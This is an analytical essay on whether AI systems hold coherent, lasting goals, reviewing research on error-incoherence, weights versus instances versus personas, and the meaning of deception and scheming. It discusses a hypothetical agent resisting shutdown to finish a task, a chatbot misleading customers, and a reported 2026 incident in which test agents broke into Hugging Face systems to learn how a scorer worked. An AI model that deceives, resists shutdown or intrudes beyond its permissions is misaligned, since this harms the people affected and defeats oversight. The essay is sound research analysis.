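A model has variance if its answers change from one attempt to the next, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer has bias and no variance. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, and it runs from 0 to 1. Hägele and colleagues suggest that consistent pursuit of a wrong goal would appear as bias, while failures caused by variance would look more like industrial accidents.

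Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance, or inconsistency between attempts. Harder questions take longer, but that doesn't fully explain the result, because even on the same question, longer attempts had more inconsistent errors than shorter ones, although they were about equally accurate.

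Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions tended to become less consistent, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems are likely to fail in inconsistent ways that do not correspond to any stable goal.

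This conclusion needs some qualification. Error-incoherence is a share, so it can rise while a model becomes more reliable. For example:

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older model | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 50% |
| Newer model | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 80% |

The newer model's errors are less coherent, but it makes far fewer of them and also behaves less erratically overall.

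Making a consistent mistake in an exam is also quite different from having a goal, and Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear objectives. They say that when developers train a system towards a badly specified objective, the resulting bias could dominate as other errors shrink. The paper therefore offers little reassurance about a system that has learned the wrong objective well.

Variance also builds up only if nothing corrects it. Averaging several answers reduced it as expected, and giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in most of them. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent in the real world often cannot undo an action and try again. But it can notice a mistake and repair it, and an agent that completes tasks lasting many hours must do this fairly often. The longer the tasks agents can complete, the less likely it seems that their behaviour becomes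 mostly random.

Finally, the study compares separate attempts by the same model. Thirty attempts could end in 30 different ways even if the model persistently pursued something within each one. In that case, we might call the model incoherent, but not the individual attempts.

### Weights, conversation or persona

When we say that a language model wants something, we could be referring to its weights, an instance, or a persona. The weights are the numbers that training has fixed, and they are the same in every conversation. An instance is the weights together with the text of one conversation. A persona is a character that the model adopts, such as a helpful assistant, and it can appear in many conversations or disappear in the middle of one. Smolin and Wilder take these three candidates from recent philosophy, including Goldstein and Lederman's *What does ChatGPT want?* (2025) and Beckmann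 and Butlin's *Where is the mind?* (2026).

Smolin and Wilder also ran an experiment on the first two. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each write five separate pieces of reasoning about each case without giving a probability, then asked for a probability five separate times after each piece. With 30 cases, this gave 750 answers per model in each domain. Typically, about half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning the model was continuing. So two conversations that start from the same patient's profile can arrive at different beliefs, as two doctors with the same training might.

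The conversations still had a lot in common. A belief that Smolin and Wilder inferred from one piece of reasoning usually helped somewhat to predict decisions that followed a different piece about the same case. It helped more, sometimes much more, to predict decisions that followed the piece it was inferred from. They conclude that attributing different beliefs to different instances will sometimes be useful.

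Khan and colleagues had models play a hiring manager, an applicant or a careers coach and compare pairs of job application letters. The role shifted several of the models' apparent cultural preferences, even though it should have made little difference to which letter was better. A preference measured in one role may therefore not hold in another.

The safety argument usually concerns a goal that lasts, and how long a goal lasts depends on what holds it:

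| What holds the goal | What would end it | How it could last longer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One conversation | the end of the conversation | notes, or messages to other conversations |
| A persona | the model drops the character | prompts or training that bring the character back |
| The weights | developers retrain or retire the model | somebody or something copies the weights |

A goal that lasts for only one conversation could make an agent resist shutdown without giving it any reason to resist retraining. Suppose an agent is halfway through a programming task when it reads that its developer will retrain the model next month. If its only goal is to finish the task, it has no reason to interfere, because the task will be over by then. It would have a reason only if it cared about what later instances will do. But it would have a reason to resist being switched off this afternoon, because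 that would stop the task.

A goal in the weights would be more worrying than one in the prompt, because it would reappear under every prompt. Christiano thought the risk argument needed this kind of wanting. The rankings that Mazeika and colleagues found could reflect such goals, since they came from thousands of separate questions, but Zhou and Ackerman found no sign that such rankings made models work harder. The goals that agents have been shown to work towards, such as building a tower or fixing a program, come from the prompt. So at present, the best evidence for lasting preferences comes from the rankings, while the best evidence for persistent pursuit comes from goals set by prompts. The reaction to harmful causes is a partial exception, because it seems to come from training and changes what the models do.

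Separate instances could also share a goal that isn't in the weights. An agent that leaves notes for its successor, or sends messages to other agents, can pass on a goal that began in a single prompt. Testing the weights with fresh prompts would not reveal that goal.

### Attributing a motive

Researchers who describe an AI system as deceiving or scheming seem to attribute a motive to it, but they can avoid this by choosing a suitable definition. Park and colleagues, in *AI deception* (2024), define deception as systematically causing others to have false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. This definition refers to the beliefs of the people misled and does not require the system to literally have beliefs or goals. The system's behaviour only has to mislead people regularly, in a way that serves some other outcome.

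Smolin and Wilder use the stricter, everyday sense, in which deceiving people means knowingly misleading them. Suppose a hotel's chatbot tells every customer that only two rooms are left. If it does this because training rewarded it for bookings, it is deceptive by Park and colleagues' definition, whatever it believes. To find out whether it knows better, we could ask it in several other ways how many rooms are free and infer a belief from the answers, as in the kidney disease experiment. Customers are misled either way, but the hotel needs to know what the chatbot believes to fix the problem. If it believes that 40 rooms are free, the hotel needs to change how it treats customers. If it has the wrong booking data, correcting the data may be enough.

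Scheming requires more, because it means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers were too ready to see human traits in animals, relied too much on anecdotes and descriptions, and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. They urge scheming researchers to avoid the same mistakes. A transcript can show that a model once wrote something sinister, but to show that the model has a goal, researchers also need to say in advance what it would do differently without that goal.

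A recent incident shows what knowing an agent's motive can add to a record of its actions. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers. Hugging Face had to deal with the same intrusion whatever the motive, and a list of the machines the agents entered would be enough to establish that it happened.

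The two motives lead to different predictions about what would have prevented the break-in. If the agents were trying to understand the scorer, telling them how it worked should have removed most of their reason to break in, while moving the answers somewhere safer would have made little difference. If they wanted the answers, we would expect the opposite. Researchers could test this by repeating the exercise in a sealed copy of the network, with the scoring rules in the prompt for half of the runs. This would address much of Summerfield and colleagues' complaint about anecdotes. Someone who agrees with Searle that the agents had no real motives could also accept the test, because it concerns only what they would have done in other circumstances.

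OpenAI would also need to know where the motive came from. If it came from the instructions for this test or spread through messages between the agents, rewriting the instructions or cutting off the messages might be enough to prevent a repeat. If training had given the model a general tendency to find out how a scorer works by any available means, the same thing could happen in a test unrelated to hacking.
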